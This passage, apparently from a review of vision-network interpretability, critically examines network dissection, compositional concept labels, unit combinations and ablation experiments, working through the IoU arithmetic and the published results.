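Functions A and B, the one-pixel examples behind the theorems, show that a viewer can score perfectly in a forced choice without being able to predict the activation for medium gray. A viewer who sees only the functions' extremes, and has to say which of two other images activates the unit more, will pick the brighter one. Neither function ever decreases, so this choice is right unless the two activations are equal.

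An average accuracy of 82% also means that participants are wrong in 18% of trials, and those trials could include the units and images that the theorems describe.

Participants also assume that images that look alike will activate a unit to a similar degree. The automated judge relies only on this assumption. The theorems don't require it to hold, but the results suggest that it often does for trained units when the photographs come from the extremes of the activation range. Similarity to the references is much less useful for photographs closer to the middle of the range, and by the 99th percentile it hardly helps participants if the references are visualizations.

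In Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's study of nine networks, people who felt sure of an answer were more often right for almost all the networks when the references were photographs, but for two at most when they were visualizations. This is consistent with the point that viewers can't tell from the extremes alone which units will mislead them.

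## How closely single-concept labels fit labelled images

A concept label is easier to test than a feature visualization, because people have already marked where its concept appears in thousands of photographs. In network dissection, Bau and colleagues accept a label only if the intersection over union (IoU) between the unit's highly activated regions and the marked regions exceeds 0.04.

### What a passing score means

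Suppose that a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, that people marked 1,000 pixels as "dog", and that the two regions share *s* pixels. Then

IoU = *s* / (2,000 − *s*)

which reaches 0.04 when *s* is about 77. The unit can therefore earn the label "dog" even though 92% of its active region lies outside the dogs and 92% of the dogs' area lies outside its active region.

A match this loose is still far better than chance. If each region covered 0.5% of the dataset's pixels and the two were unrelated, they would share about 5 pixels instead of 77. But dissection compares every unit with 1,197 concepts and keeps the best match, which makes a chance match more likely.

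A low score doesn't always mean a poor match, though. Dissection sets each unit's threshold so that the unit counts as active at 0.5% of all positions, however common its concept is. Suppose that sky covers 10% of all pixels. Even if a unit's whole active region were sky, the union of the two regions would still be the full 10%, so the IoU could not exceed 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. Rare concepts have the opposite problem, because the threshold makes the unit active over a larger area than the concept covers. In both cases, the highest possible IoU is the smaller share of pixels divided by the larger one:

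| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 0.05% | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 1 |
| 2% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.025 |

These ceilings are approximate, because a unit isn't always active on exactly 0.5% of the pixels that count. Bau and colleagues set the threshold on the coarse grid of activations but apply it after enlarging the grid, which can change the active area slightly. They also leave out images that have no annotation of the concept's type, which can change the ceiling much more. Leaving out images makes no difference for colors, because every pixel in Broden, their probing dataset, has one of eleven color names. A color of average frequency covers about 9% of the pixels, so its ceiling is about 0.055. But only about a tenth of Broden's images have texture labels. A unit that fired only in those images would be active on about 5% of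 their pixels, and its ceiling for a texture that covers 10% of them would be 0.5 instead of 0.05.

### Which units pass

Bau and colleagues ranked networks by the number of distinct concepts their units matched, so ten units labelled "dog" count once. ResNet matched the most concepts in the last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. In the longer 2017 paper, Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet, which came second. Networks trained to recognize scenes matched more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because detecting the many objects in a scene helps to classify it. The ranking also partly reflects size, since the ResNet tested has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer and AlexNet has 256. Relative to the number of units, VGG matched the most concepts.

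In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) dissected the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier twice, once with each of two parts of Broden. Of the layer's 512 units, 123 passed the 0.04 cut-off both times.

Some units score far above the cut-off. Zhou and colleagues found units for "bus" and "airplane" in DenseNet and ResNet with an IoU above 0.25. If the unit's active region and the labelled region are the same size, an IoU above 0.25 means that more than 40% of each region overlaps the other.

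The concepts also change with depth. For the rating experiment on AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues also sorted the units that people had found interpretable by kind of description:

| Kind of description | Units in first layer | Units in fifth layer | Dissection labels accepted in fifth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 36 | 12 | 67% |
| Texture | 19 | 23 | 39% |
| Material | 0 | 8 | 75% |
| Object part | 0 | 16 | 75% |
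| Object | 2 | 114 | 75% |
| Scene | 0 | 21 | 86% |

Network dissection's labels are weakest for textures. Raters accepted 96% of the texture descriptions that people had written for units in the fifth layer, but only 39% of dissection's labels for the same units.

Dissection also gave a sensible result for a network trained to add color to gray photographs. It found almost no color detectors in that network, whose input contains no color.

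### Random mixtures of units

In the rotation experiment, Bau and colleagues' random mixtures of AlexNet's units matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units did. If almost any function of an image could match one of the 1,197 concepts at such a low cut-off, the mixtures would have matched about as many as the original units. Smaller rotations, which mix the units less, caused a smaller drop.

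Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet. The number of matched concepts fell in both. They also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations by retraining AlexNet's later layers. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

This experiment is the best evidence that dissection labels reflect something real, because it tested the random mixtures against the same 1,197 concepts, with the same cut-off, as the units. It also shows why it is useful to score a unit on a whole dataset. For some concepts, such as heads, the top-activating images of a random mixture looked very consistent, and only the IoU showed that the match was weaker.

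Single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do, but a carefully chosen combination might match a concept better than any single unit. Bau and colleagues cite earlier work in which concepts often aligned with several units together. The advantage of single units also depends on training. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of concepts that AlexNet's units matched, while accuracy rose slightly from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets the network rotate its activations as it learns.

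### Is the match too weak to count?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) finds these results unimpressive. Bau and colleagues don't explain why they chose an IoU threshold of 0.04. The best units they show reach an IoU of only about 0.30, which Freiesleben describes as a 30% match.

That description is a little harsh, because two equal-sized regions with an IoU of 0.30 share 46% of their area, and the fixed threshold keeps scores low for many concepts however well a unit detects them. The complaint about the cut-off is fair. Bau and colleagues reply in effect that other cut-offs give the same ranking of networks, but this doesn't show whether a particular label fits.

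Freiesleben adds that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the threshold for any concept, that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, and that up to 37 units share the label "airplane". The first claim may rest on a misreading of a plot by Zhou and colleagues, which shows the number of distinct concepts divided by the number of units and so counts all 37 airplane units once. A quarter of Broden's concepts is about 300, so for a layer of 2,048 units this ratio would be about 15% even if every unit passed.

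The low share of concepts is weak evidence about whether the labels are accurate, since a classifier may not need most of Broden's concepts. But the low share does limit what dissection can explain. If 37 units share one label, readers also can't tell from the label how those units differ.

### Detectors that miss most of their objects

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that a network trained only to classify scenes develops units that detect objects. This finding predates network dissection and was based on the images that most activated each unit. They counted a unit as an object detector if people judged that more than 75% of its top 60 images showed the same thing.

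Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined how such units respond to all the other images. They ran AlexNet on ImageNet's training photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers. For each unit, they measured how many images of a class activated it above a given level (the hit rate) and how many of the images above that level belonged to other classes (the false alarms).

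Unit 1199 in layer fc6 is a poorer detector of Monarch butterflies than it looks from its top 60 images, 59 of which show one. The photographs include 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold just below the top 60 detects only 5% of them.

That figure alone is not evidence against the unit being a Monarch detector, since even a perfect detector could have at most 60 Monarchs in its top 60 images. The spread of activations is evidence against this. The unit's highest activation was 95, but its average on Monarch images was only 39, and 72 of those images did not activate it at all.

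Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies at the cost of more false alarms. Gale and colleagues looked for the best compromise by maximizing a score called informedness:

informedness = hit rate + share of other images below the threshold − 1

Unit 1199 scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs.

The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because only about one image in 580 is a Monarch. Suppose that 94% of Monarchs and 12% of the other images exceed a threshold. The informedness is then 0.82, but about 86,000 other images and fewer than 1,200 Monarchs exceed the threshold, so almost 99% of the images above it are false alarms. A unit can therefore separate a rare class from most other images and still be a bad basis for concluding that the class is present.

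Gale and colleagues also measured the hit rate with no false alarms. The best hidden unit, another one for Monarchs, responded more strongly to 8% of the Monarch images than to any image of something else. A single mislabelled photograph could spoil such a strict test, but hit rates stayed low when they allowed 5% false alarms.

Their explanation is that such units respond to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If the feature were a pattern of black veins on orange, photographs with open wings filling the frame would take nearly all of the top 60 places. A distant butterfly with folded wings would hardly activate the unit, and thousands of other photographs would contain enough of the pattern to activate it moderately.

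Gale and colleagues then tested units that dissection had identified as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 belonged to one of three bus classes, and counted the buses among each unit's top 100 images:

| Network and training data | "Bus" units | Buses in top 100 for the unit with the highest IoU | Most buses in top 100 for any of these units |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 7 | 45 and 53 (two units tied) | 53 |
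| GoogLeNet, scenes | 17 | 27 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0 | 58 |

All 49 units responded more strongly on average to buses than to other images, so the label describes a real tendency. A random set of 100 photographs would contain 0.3 buses on average, so 58 is very high. But eight of the 25 units in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet had no buses in their top 100 images, including the unit with the highest IoU. Units with a higher IoU on Broden were not reliably better at picking out buses in ImageNet.

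The test probably overcounts false alarms. ImageNet gives each photograph one class, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm even if it contains a bus. Dissection also scores regions, whereas Gale and colleagues tested whole images. But neither difference easily explains why one bus detector's top 100 images include no photograph labelled as a bus.

### How labels depend on the photographs

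A dissection label describes how a unit responds to a particular probing dataset. If the label applies to the unit more generally, it should still fit when the unit is tested on different photographs.

Drawing a new sample from the same collection is about the mildest change one can make. Yan and colleagues measured its effect with their resampling procedure, in which each sample from Broden repeated some photographs and left out about 37%. For each unit, they recorded how often the most frequent label came up in 100 runs. These are the averages for dissection and CLIP-Dissect, which scores words with an image-text model:

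| Network | Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% |

For ConvNeXt, a unit's most frequent dissection label appeared in little more than a quarter of the runs, and about seven labels per unit were needed to cover 90% of them. A label from a single run is therefore unreliable for that network. The transformer's high figure suggests that its labels depend little on sampling luck, but they may still be inaccurate, since a label with a low score can rank first in every run if all the others score even lower.

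Noise in the probing images also changes labels. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added Gaussian noise to these images and relabelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. With pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 changed 17.6% of the dissection labels and 41.8% of the descriptions from MILAN, which writes a phrase for each unit. At 0.02, the figures were 6.1% and 28.7%. At 0.01, noise changed fewer than 1% of the dissection labels but 18.4% of the MILAN descriptions.

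The two methods are not strictly comparable here, because a dissection label counts as changed if the word is different, while MILAN's descriptions can differ in wording but mean the same thing. Srivastava and colleagues therefore measured similarity in meaning automatically, with a cut-off based on 500 pairs of descriptions they had checked by hand. Some changes could also be correct, because noise alters the activations themselves and a unit may respond to different things in noisy photographs.

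Replacing the whole collection has a larger effect. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled the units of their ResNet-18 once with ADE20k, which has 19,733 images, and once with Pascal, which has 10,103. Of the 123 units that passed with both, 60 received very different labels (69 in the appendix). Unit 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

One possible reason is that these units are polysemantic, and each dataset reveals a different concept they respond to. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue against this because a unit's label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 in the other. But many of those scores are exactly 0.0, some probably because the datasets use different words for the same object. Buses are labelled "bus" in Pascal and "autobus" in ADE20k, so a unit can score zero for "bus" in ADE20k even if it responds strongly to buses.

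Differences in vocabulary between the datasets can't explain every change in label. Unit 257 scored 0.279 for "bus" in Pascal, the highest score in the comparison, but its label in ADE20k was "tent", with a score of 0.042. Dissection keeps the best-scoring concept, so ADE20k's "autobus" can't have scored higher than 0.042.

Part of the reason may be that a concept appears more often in some datasets than in others. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Dissection counts a unit as active on 0.5% of positions in either dataset, so a perfect dog detector could score well in Pascal but have a much lower maximum score in ADE20k. The same unit might then get a different label in ADE20k.

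Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with images similar to those it was trained on, but such images rarely have the detailed annotations that dissection needs. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) avoids the need for these annotations by using a segmentation model to mark the regions for any concepts a user lists. Its labels can combine several concepts, and they depend on how accurately the segmentation model marks each one.

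## Labels that combine several concepts

Network dissection labels a unit with the best single concept on a list, even if that concept covers only a small part of what activates the unit. Letting the label combine several concepts can show what the single concept leaves out. If "water" is the right label, then "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" should not fit the unit much better. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for the best formulas of this kind for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They used ADE20k, with 1,105 concepts, as the probing dataset and kept network dissection's activation threshold and IoU score.

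### How the search builds a formula

Each operation in a formula acts on pixels. "Water OR river" marks every pixel that people annotated as either one, AND keeps only the pixels that carry both annotations, and AND NOT removes pixels. With these three operations there are about 12 billion ways to chain just three different concepts, too many to try for every unit. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which extends only the most promising formulas:

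1. Compute the IoU of every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every concept on the list, using each operation in turn.
3. Compute the IoU of the new formulas, about 33,000 of them, and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the maximum length, then choose the formula with the highest IoU.

With a maximum length of one, this is ordinary network dissection.

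The formula about water belongs to unit 483. The pixel counts below are invented, but they give the same rounded scores that Mu and Andreas report. Suppose that the unit is active on 1,000 pixels:

| Label | Pixels it marks | Shared with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 3,000 | 500 | 500 / 3,500 = 0.14 |
| river | 1,000 | 150 | 150 / 1,850 = 0.08 |
| water OR river | 4,000 | 650 | 650 / 4,350 = 0.15 |
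| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 3,600 | 630 | 630 / 3,970 = 0.16 |

"River" is a poor label by itself, but adding it to "water" helps. The combined label covers another 150 of the unit's active pixels, along with another 850 inactive ones. Adding "NOT blue" excludes 380 inactive pixels but also 20 active ones.

A simple rule says when a clause helps. Let *I* be the number of pixels that the label and the unit share, and *U* the size of their union. If an OR clause adds *h* active and *m* inactive pixels, the new score is (*I* + *h*) / (*U* + *m*), which is higher than before exactly when

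*h* / *m* > *I* / *U*

For "river", *h*/*m* is 150/850 = 0.18, which is higher than the old score of 0.14. An AND NOT clause helps when *h*/*m* for the pixels it removes is lower than the current score. For "blue", this ratio is 20/380 = 0.05.

For this unit, the single label holds up fairly well, since the whole formula raises the score only from 0.14 to 0.16. (Another figure in the same paper gives the formula 0.13, so a difference this small may mean nothing.)

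### What longer formulas add

Across all units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten, an increase of 68%. Beyond ten concepts it hardly rose further. The paper's appendix goes through the units in order, without picking out good examples, and the gains vary a great deal:

| Unit | Best single concept | IoU, 1 concept | IoU, up to 3 | IoU, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
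| 0 | reception | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| 3 | auditorium | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.230 |
| 7 | vineyard | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| 16 | indoor ice skating rink | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| 24 | fireplace | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.060 |

Unit 7's three-concept formula is "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field", so the unit seems to respond to fields of plants, and the label "vineyard" was too narrow. Dissection's label for unit 106, "bullring", also seems too narrow. It scores 0.05, while the unit's ten-concept formula, which lists pitches, courts and baseball fields, scores 0.17. Unit 16's longest formula, by contrast, adds windmills to a list of sports halls. The unit also fails dissection's cut-off of 0.04 with one concept but passes with three, so the same cut-off is more lenient for formulas.

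Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random units by hand. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated things. The 88 fell into three groups:

- 50 had formulas whose words are related, such as "sink OR bathtub OR toilet".
- 28 had formulas whose words look unrelated but whose images share a visual pattern. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" belongs to a unit that seems to detect vertical rails, for which the dataset has no annotation.
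- 10 had formulas that narrow a concept down, such as the one about water that isn't blue.

The 31% figure depends heavily on judgments like the one about rails. Someone who looks long enough may find a common pattern in almost any set of photographs, and a less inventive person would have counted some of those 28 units as polysemantic.

Longer formulas are also more likely to be unique to one unit. At length one, 15 units shared the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belonged to a single unit, compared with 97% at length three. This partly answers Freiesleben's complaint about the many units labelled "airplane". But with billions of possible formulas, two units would rarely get the same one even if they responded to nearly the same things.

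To relate interpretability to accuracy, Mu and Andreas measured how often the network classified a photograph correctly when a given unit was active. Accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU, but the correlation was weak (0.31) and doesn't necessarily mean that interpretable units make the network more accurate. Some scenes may be easy both to classify and to describe with ADE20k's concepts. In a language model they studied the same way, the correlation was −0.60, because the units with the best-fitting formulas were the ones that relied on shallow cues such as the word "nobody".

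### Why a higher score is not enough

The best score can't fall as the maximum length grows, because the longer formulas include the shorter ones. For example, "aqueduct OR aqueduct" marks the same pixels as "aqueduct". This padding occurs in practice, as in the ten-concept formula for unit 26, which lists both "aqueduct" and "viaduct" twice. A higher IoU therefore doesn't show that the shorter label is wrong.

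A clause can also raise the score with very little overlap. At a score of 0.06, an OR clause helps if it adds fewer than about 17 inactive pixels for each active one, so the unit can be inactive on 94% of the added region. Even then, the unit is active in that region about 11 times as often as it is across all positions (0.5%), so a clause that raises the score across hundreds of photographs is unlikely to do so by chance. Chance is a bigger risk for concepts that appear in only a handful of photographs, and the search chooses from over a thousand concepts at every step.

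It helps to look at measures that the search did not maximize. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, computed several for a ResNet-18, comparing dissection's labels with three-concept formulas. These are averages over units:

| Measure | Single concept | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of the unit's active area that the label covers | 0.14 | 0.15 |
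| Share of the label's area where the unit is active | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Share of images with the label where the unit's active region overlaps it | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Similarity of the unit's activations when only the labelled region is visible | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Only IoU improves clearly, and two of the measures get slightly worse. The most disappointing result is in the second row, where the formulas still leave an average of about 85% of the unit's active area unexplained, hardly less than the single concepts do.

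The fourth measure comes from an earlier paper, *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021), which named it detection accuracy and used it to compare the two kinds of label in four networks. In every network, the three-concept formula had the higher IoU for at least 99.8% of the units, but it had the higher detection accuracy for only 43% to 61%.

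This does not show that the shorter labels are better, though, because detection accuracy does not measure how completely a label describes a unit. Suppose a unit responds to 60 of 100 photographs of vineyards and to 40 of 100 photographs of orchards. "Vineyard" scores 60% and "vineyard OR orchard" scores 50%, even though the longer label describes the unit better. If no photograph contains both concepts, the score of an OR formula is a weighted average of the scores of its parts, so it can never exceed the higher of those scores.

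Makinwa and colleagues used detection accuracy more sensibly, to decide when to stop the search. The search still ranks formulas by IoU, but it ends once detection accuracy no longer improves. Under this rule, 245 of ResNet-18's 512 units kept a single concept. For 179 of those, the researchers judged that the single concept summarized the longer formula.

### Labels for weaker activations

All these formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues wanted labels for the rest too. They used a clustering algorithm to sort each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges, then searched for the best three-concept formula in each range:

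| Activation range | Mean IoU | Share of units with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

A default label, such as "black OR blue OR gray", fits part of almost any photograph. La Rosa and colleagues identified these labels as defaults by running the same search on untrained networks, where every activation range got such a label.

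The least informative labels thus have the highest scores, probably because large regions overlap a lot by chance. Two unrelated regions that cover 34% and 54% of all pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.26, close to the average in the weakest range. IoU scores are therefore not comparable between ranges, or between any labels that cover very different areas.

For the strongest activations in untrained networks, the search found unions of colors. If it could produce a formula like "sink OR bathtub OR toilet" from any activations at all, it should have produced object formulas for these networks too. The object formulas of trained networks must therefore depend at least partly on training.

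Some units respond to related concepts at every activation level. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets, in more specific settings as its activation rises. Other units respond to unrelated concepts at different levels, such as unit 368, whose labels involve windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged that about 85% respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in the full activation range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that their judgment is subjective. Part of the increase also comes from using five formulas per unit instead of one, which gives more chances to find an unrelated concept.

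*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* repeated the five-range analysis using a segmentation model instead of people to mark the concepts. Mean IoU fell from 0.212 in the weakest range to 0.079 in the strongest, similar to the fall from 0.219 to 0.070 with human annotations.

### Concepts that need several units

A formula describes one unit with several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, studied the reverse case, in which it takes several units to represent one concept. For each concept, they learned a weight *w*ₖ for every unit *k* in a layer and marked a position as containing the concept when

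σ( Σ *w*ₖ · 1[*A*ₖ > *T*ₖ] ) > 1/2

*A*ₖ is the unit's activation at that position and *T*ₖ is its usual threshold, so each unit above its threshold adds its own weight to the total. As in the Machine Interpretability Score, σ is greater than 1/2 when the total is positive.

A weighted combination has an unfair advantage over a single unit, just as a long formula has over a short one. Fong and Vedaldi dealt with this by learning the weights and choosing the best single unit on training images, then scoring the results on separate validation images.

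Combinations of units matched or beat the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and 91.6% in the first. Their average scores were two to four times those of the best single units in networks trained on labelled photographs, and five to six times in networks trained without such labels. In the fifth layer, combinations performed best with 8 units for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colors.

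Part of this gain may come from the fixed threshold, which caps a single unit's score for large concepts, whereas 16 units together can be active on up to 8% of positions. This could be why colors needed so many units. But the threshold can't explain the whole gain, because Fong and Vedaldi also tested how well units' average activations, with no threshold, identify which images contain a concept. In that test, combinations matched or beat the best single unit for 88.1% of concepts.

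Single units are still informative. In the fifth layer, a unit's IoU for a concept correlated significantly with its weight for 82% of concepts, so a unit labelled "dog" will usually be one of the main contributors to a combination that finds dogs. The mistake would be to take it for the network's only dog detector. (The learned weights show that the information is present in the layer, and say nothing about whether later layers use it.)

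### Telling a good fit from overfitting

Testing on held-out images revealed overfitting in Fong and Vedaldi's experiment. In the image-level test on the fifth layer, 133 combinations of units did worse than the best single unit, and 103 of those were for concepts with at most 20 training images.

The same control would work for logical formulas: search for a formula on half of the photographs, then compare its IoU on the other half with that of the best single concept. If the gain from 0.059 to 0.099 reflects real behavior, most of it should remain. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends using separate images to produce and test an explanation, but nobody seems to have published this comparison for compositional labels. Mu and Andreas, Makinwa and colleagues, and La Rosa and colleagues all scored formulas on the same dataset they had searched.

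Shuffling the labels would directly measure how much the search gains by chance. Each photograph would get another photograph's annotations, and the search would run again. Shuffling keeps the size of every concept and the way concepts occur together, but it breaks their connection to the unit, so any gain from longer formulas would come from the search alone. This control also seems to be missing. The closest result is for untrained networks, but it covers the kind of label they get, not how fast their scores rise with formula length.

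Most of the gain would probably remain under both controls. ADE20k has more than 22,000 images, and a formula can't separate two pixels with the same annotations, which limits how well it can fit chance patterns. Clauses based on rare concepts are the least trustworthy.

Recent work has instead tried to search for formulas more thoroughly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* compared beam search with its own exact method, using formulas of up to three concepts. The two methods returned different formulas for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. Even then, the scores were close. For the ResNet units where the formulas differed, the exact method raised the average score only from 0.073 to 0.077. Beam search is therefore a minor source of error. Testing on held-out images is more necessary with an exact search, because it fits the same photographs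 even more closely.

The comparison also revealed clauses that can't be tested on any photograph in the dataset. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which implies that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" marks exactly the same pixels and gets the same score. Held-out photographs from the same collection might not help distinguish the two labels, because they would probably lack the combination too.

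### Pasting objects into photographs

One way around this problem is to create the missing photograph. A correct formula should predict what happens when an object appears where it doesn't normally occur. Mu and Andreas tested this with what they call copy-paste examples. The units they had labelled feed directly into the class scores, so the weight between a unit and a class shows how much the unit contributes to that class's score. They looked for units that contribute strongly to a class but whose formula contains something odd for that class, then edited a photograph by hand to match the formula.

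One unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Pasting a cradle into a street scene changed the prediction to "fire escape", which is consistent with a unit that responds to vertical rails. Pasting laundry machines onto a forest path changed it to "viaduct". For the unit that responds to water that isn't blue, coloring the water in a swimming hole blue changed the prediction to "grotto".

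That last result involved "NOT blue", which had added only about 0.01 to the formula's IoU. A clause that barely affects the score can still describe something that changes the network's answer.

Mu and Andreas give no success rate, so these examples show that such predictions can come true but not how often. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) called the examples tantalizing but noted the lack of "large-scale measurements". In an appendix, Mu and Andreas vary the size and position of the pasted object. If the object is too small, the model's answer doesn't change. Otherwise, the igloo works quite reliably and the cradle less so.

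Some of the effects carried over to other networks. Mu and Andreas tried the same edited images on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, all trained on the same scenes. Blue water led many of the networks to predict "grotto", but the igloo did not have the same effect across them. Mu and Andreas take the shared mistake as a sign of bias in the training data.

The same edits also change other networks' answers, but this is ambiguous evidence for the formula because those networks don't contain unit 483. They may have similar units, but blue water may also change their answers through a different mechanism, and the same could then be true of the original ResNet-18. The experiment also didn't test objects that the formula doesn't mention, which might have changed the answer just as often. Mu and Andreas caution against treating their explanations as causal proof. Showing that the igloo works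 through the unit with "igloo" in its formula would require silencing that unit and pasting the igloo in again.

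## Removing or forcing units to test their labels

Mu and Andreas changed the network's predictions by editing photographs, but this doesn't show which unit was responsible for the change. To find out, researchers have to intervene on a unit directly, by setting its activation to zero or forcing it to a high value, and see how the network's output changes.

Labeling a unit "bed" can suggest both that it responds to beds and that the network uses it for beds, for example to recognize bedrooms. Freiesleben counts a concept as represented in a unit only if the unit is active when the concept is present and removing or manipulating the unit changes the role that the concept plays in the network's predictions. Dissection scores measure only the unit's response to the concept, while ablation tests only whether the network uses the unit for that concept.

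### What an ablation leaves open

Removing a unit can show that the network relies on whatever the unit responds to, but not that the unit's label is correct. Suppose a unit labelled "bed" actually responds to pillows. Removing it would still make the network worse at recognizing bedrooms, as we would expect if the label were correct, because bedrooms contain pillows.

An ablation with no effect is just as ambiguous, because another unit may do the same job. As an invented example, suppose that two units both respond to beds and each adds 6 points to the "bedroom" score, while the best rival class scores 5:

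| Units removed | "Bedroom" score | Best rival | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | bedroom |
| Either one | 6 | 5 | bedroom |
| Both | 0 | 5 | the rival |

If two units detect the same concept, removing only one may not change the network's output, even though both labels are correct and the network uses both. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing several units at once.

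Forcing a unit on also avoids the problem, since a redundant unit can still change the output when its activation is high enough. But the forced activation may be far above any that photographs produce, and the later layers may respond to it differently than they do to the unit's ordinary activations.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give the best evidence that a classifier uses its labelled units. They studied a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and labelled the 512 units in its last convolutional layer with an updated version of network dissection. This version used a segmentation model instead of human annotators to mark the concepts, and counted a unit as active at its top 1% of positions instead of its top 0.5%. The units matched 51 kinds of object,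 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colors.

Unit 150 had the label "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09, and the network had never received labels for airplanes, only for scenes such as airfields and runways. On ImageNet, a separate set of photographs, a threshold on the unit's activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6% accuracy, giving airplanes and other images equal weight. This supports the first claim for that unit, despite its low IoU.

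For the second claim, Bau and colleagues removed one unit at a time, without retraining the network, and measured how much worse it became at telling one kind of scene from all the others. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed units in groups:

| Units removed | Accuracy, ski resorts against other scenes | Accuracy, all 365 classes |
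|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The network could hardly recognize ski resorts without the 20 units most important for that scene. With only those 20, it recognized ski resorts nearly as well as before, but could recognize almost no other scenes. On average across scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene cut accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The researchers ranked units on training photographs and measured accuracy on separate ones, so they didn't just pick units that happened to matter for the test photographs.

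The network also uses the 20 units to recognize scenes other than ski resorts. Removing them lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Ski resorts are one class in 365, so getting every ski resort image wrong could account for at most 0.27 points of that drop.

Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detection in this layer is not spurious. The experiment is strong evidence that a few units carry most of the information about each scene, but weaker evidence for the labels, because the researchers chose the units by their effect and looked at the labels afterwards. "Snow" fits ski resorts very well, but houses and trees appear in many outdoor scenes, and one could probably explain why they matter to most of them. More systematically, units among the top four for many scenes tended to have a higher IoU than units that mattered for one scene or none, so the units that match concepts well are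 generally ones that the network uses.

### Trees and doors in an image generator

Bau and colleagues tested the labels more directly in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. A GAN's units are active before the picture exists, so a unit's label describes what appears in the finished picture where the unit is active, not what the unit responds to. This time they chose the units by their labels and then measured the effect.

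Researchers took a GAN trained to generate pictures of churches and set to zero the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings and other objects stayed as they were, and the GAN filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

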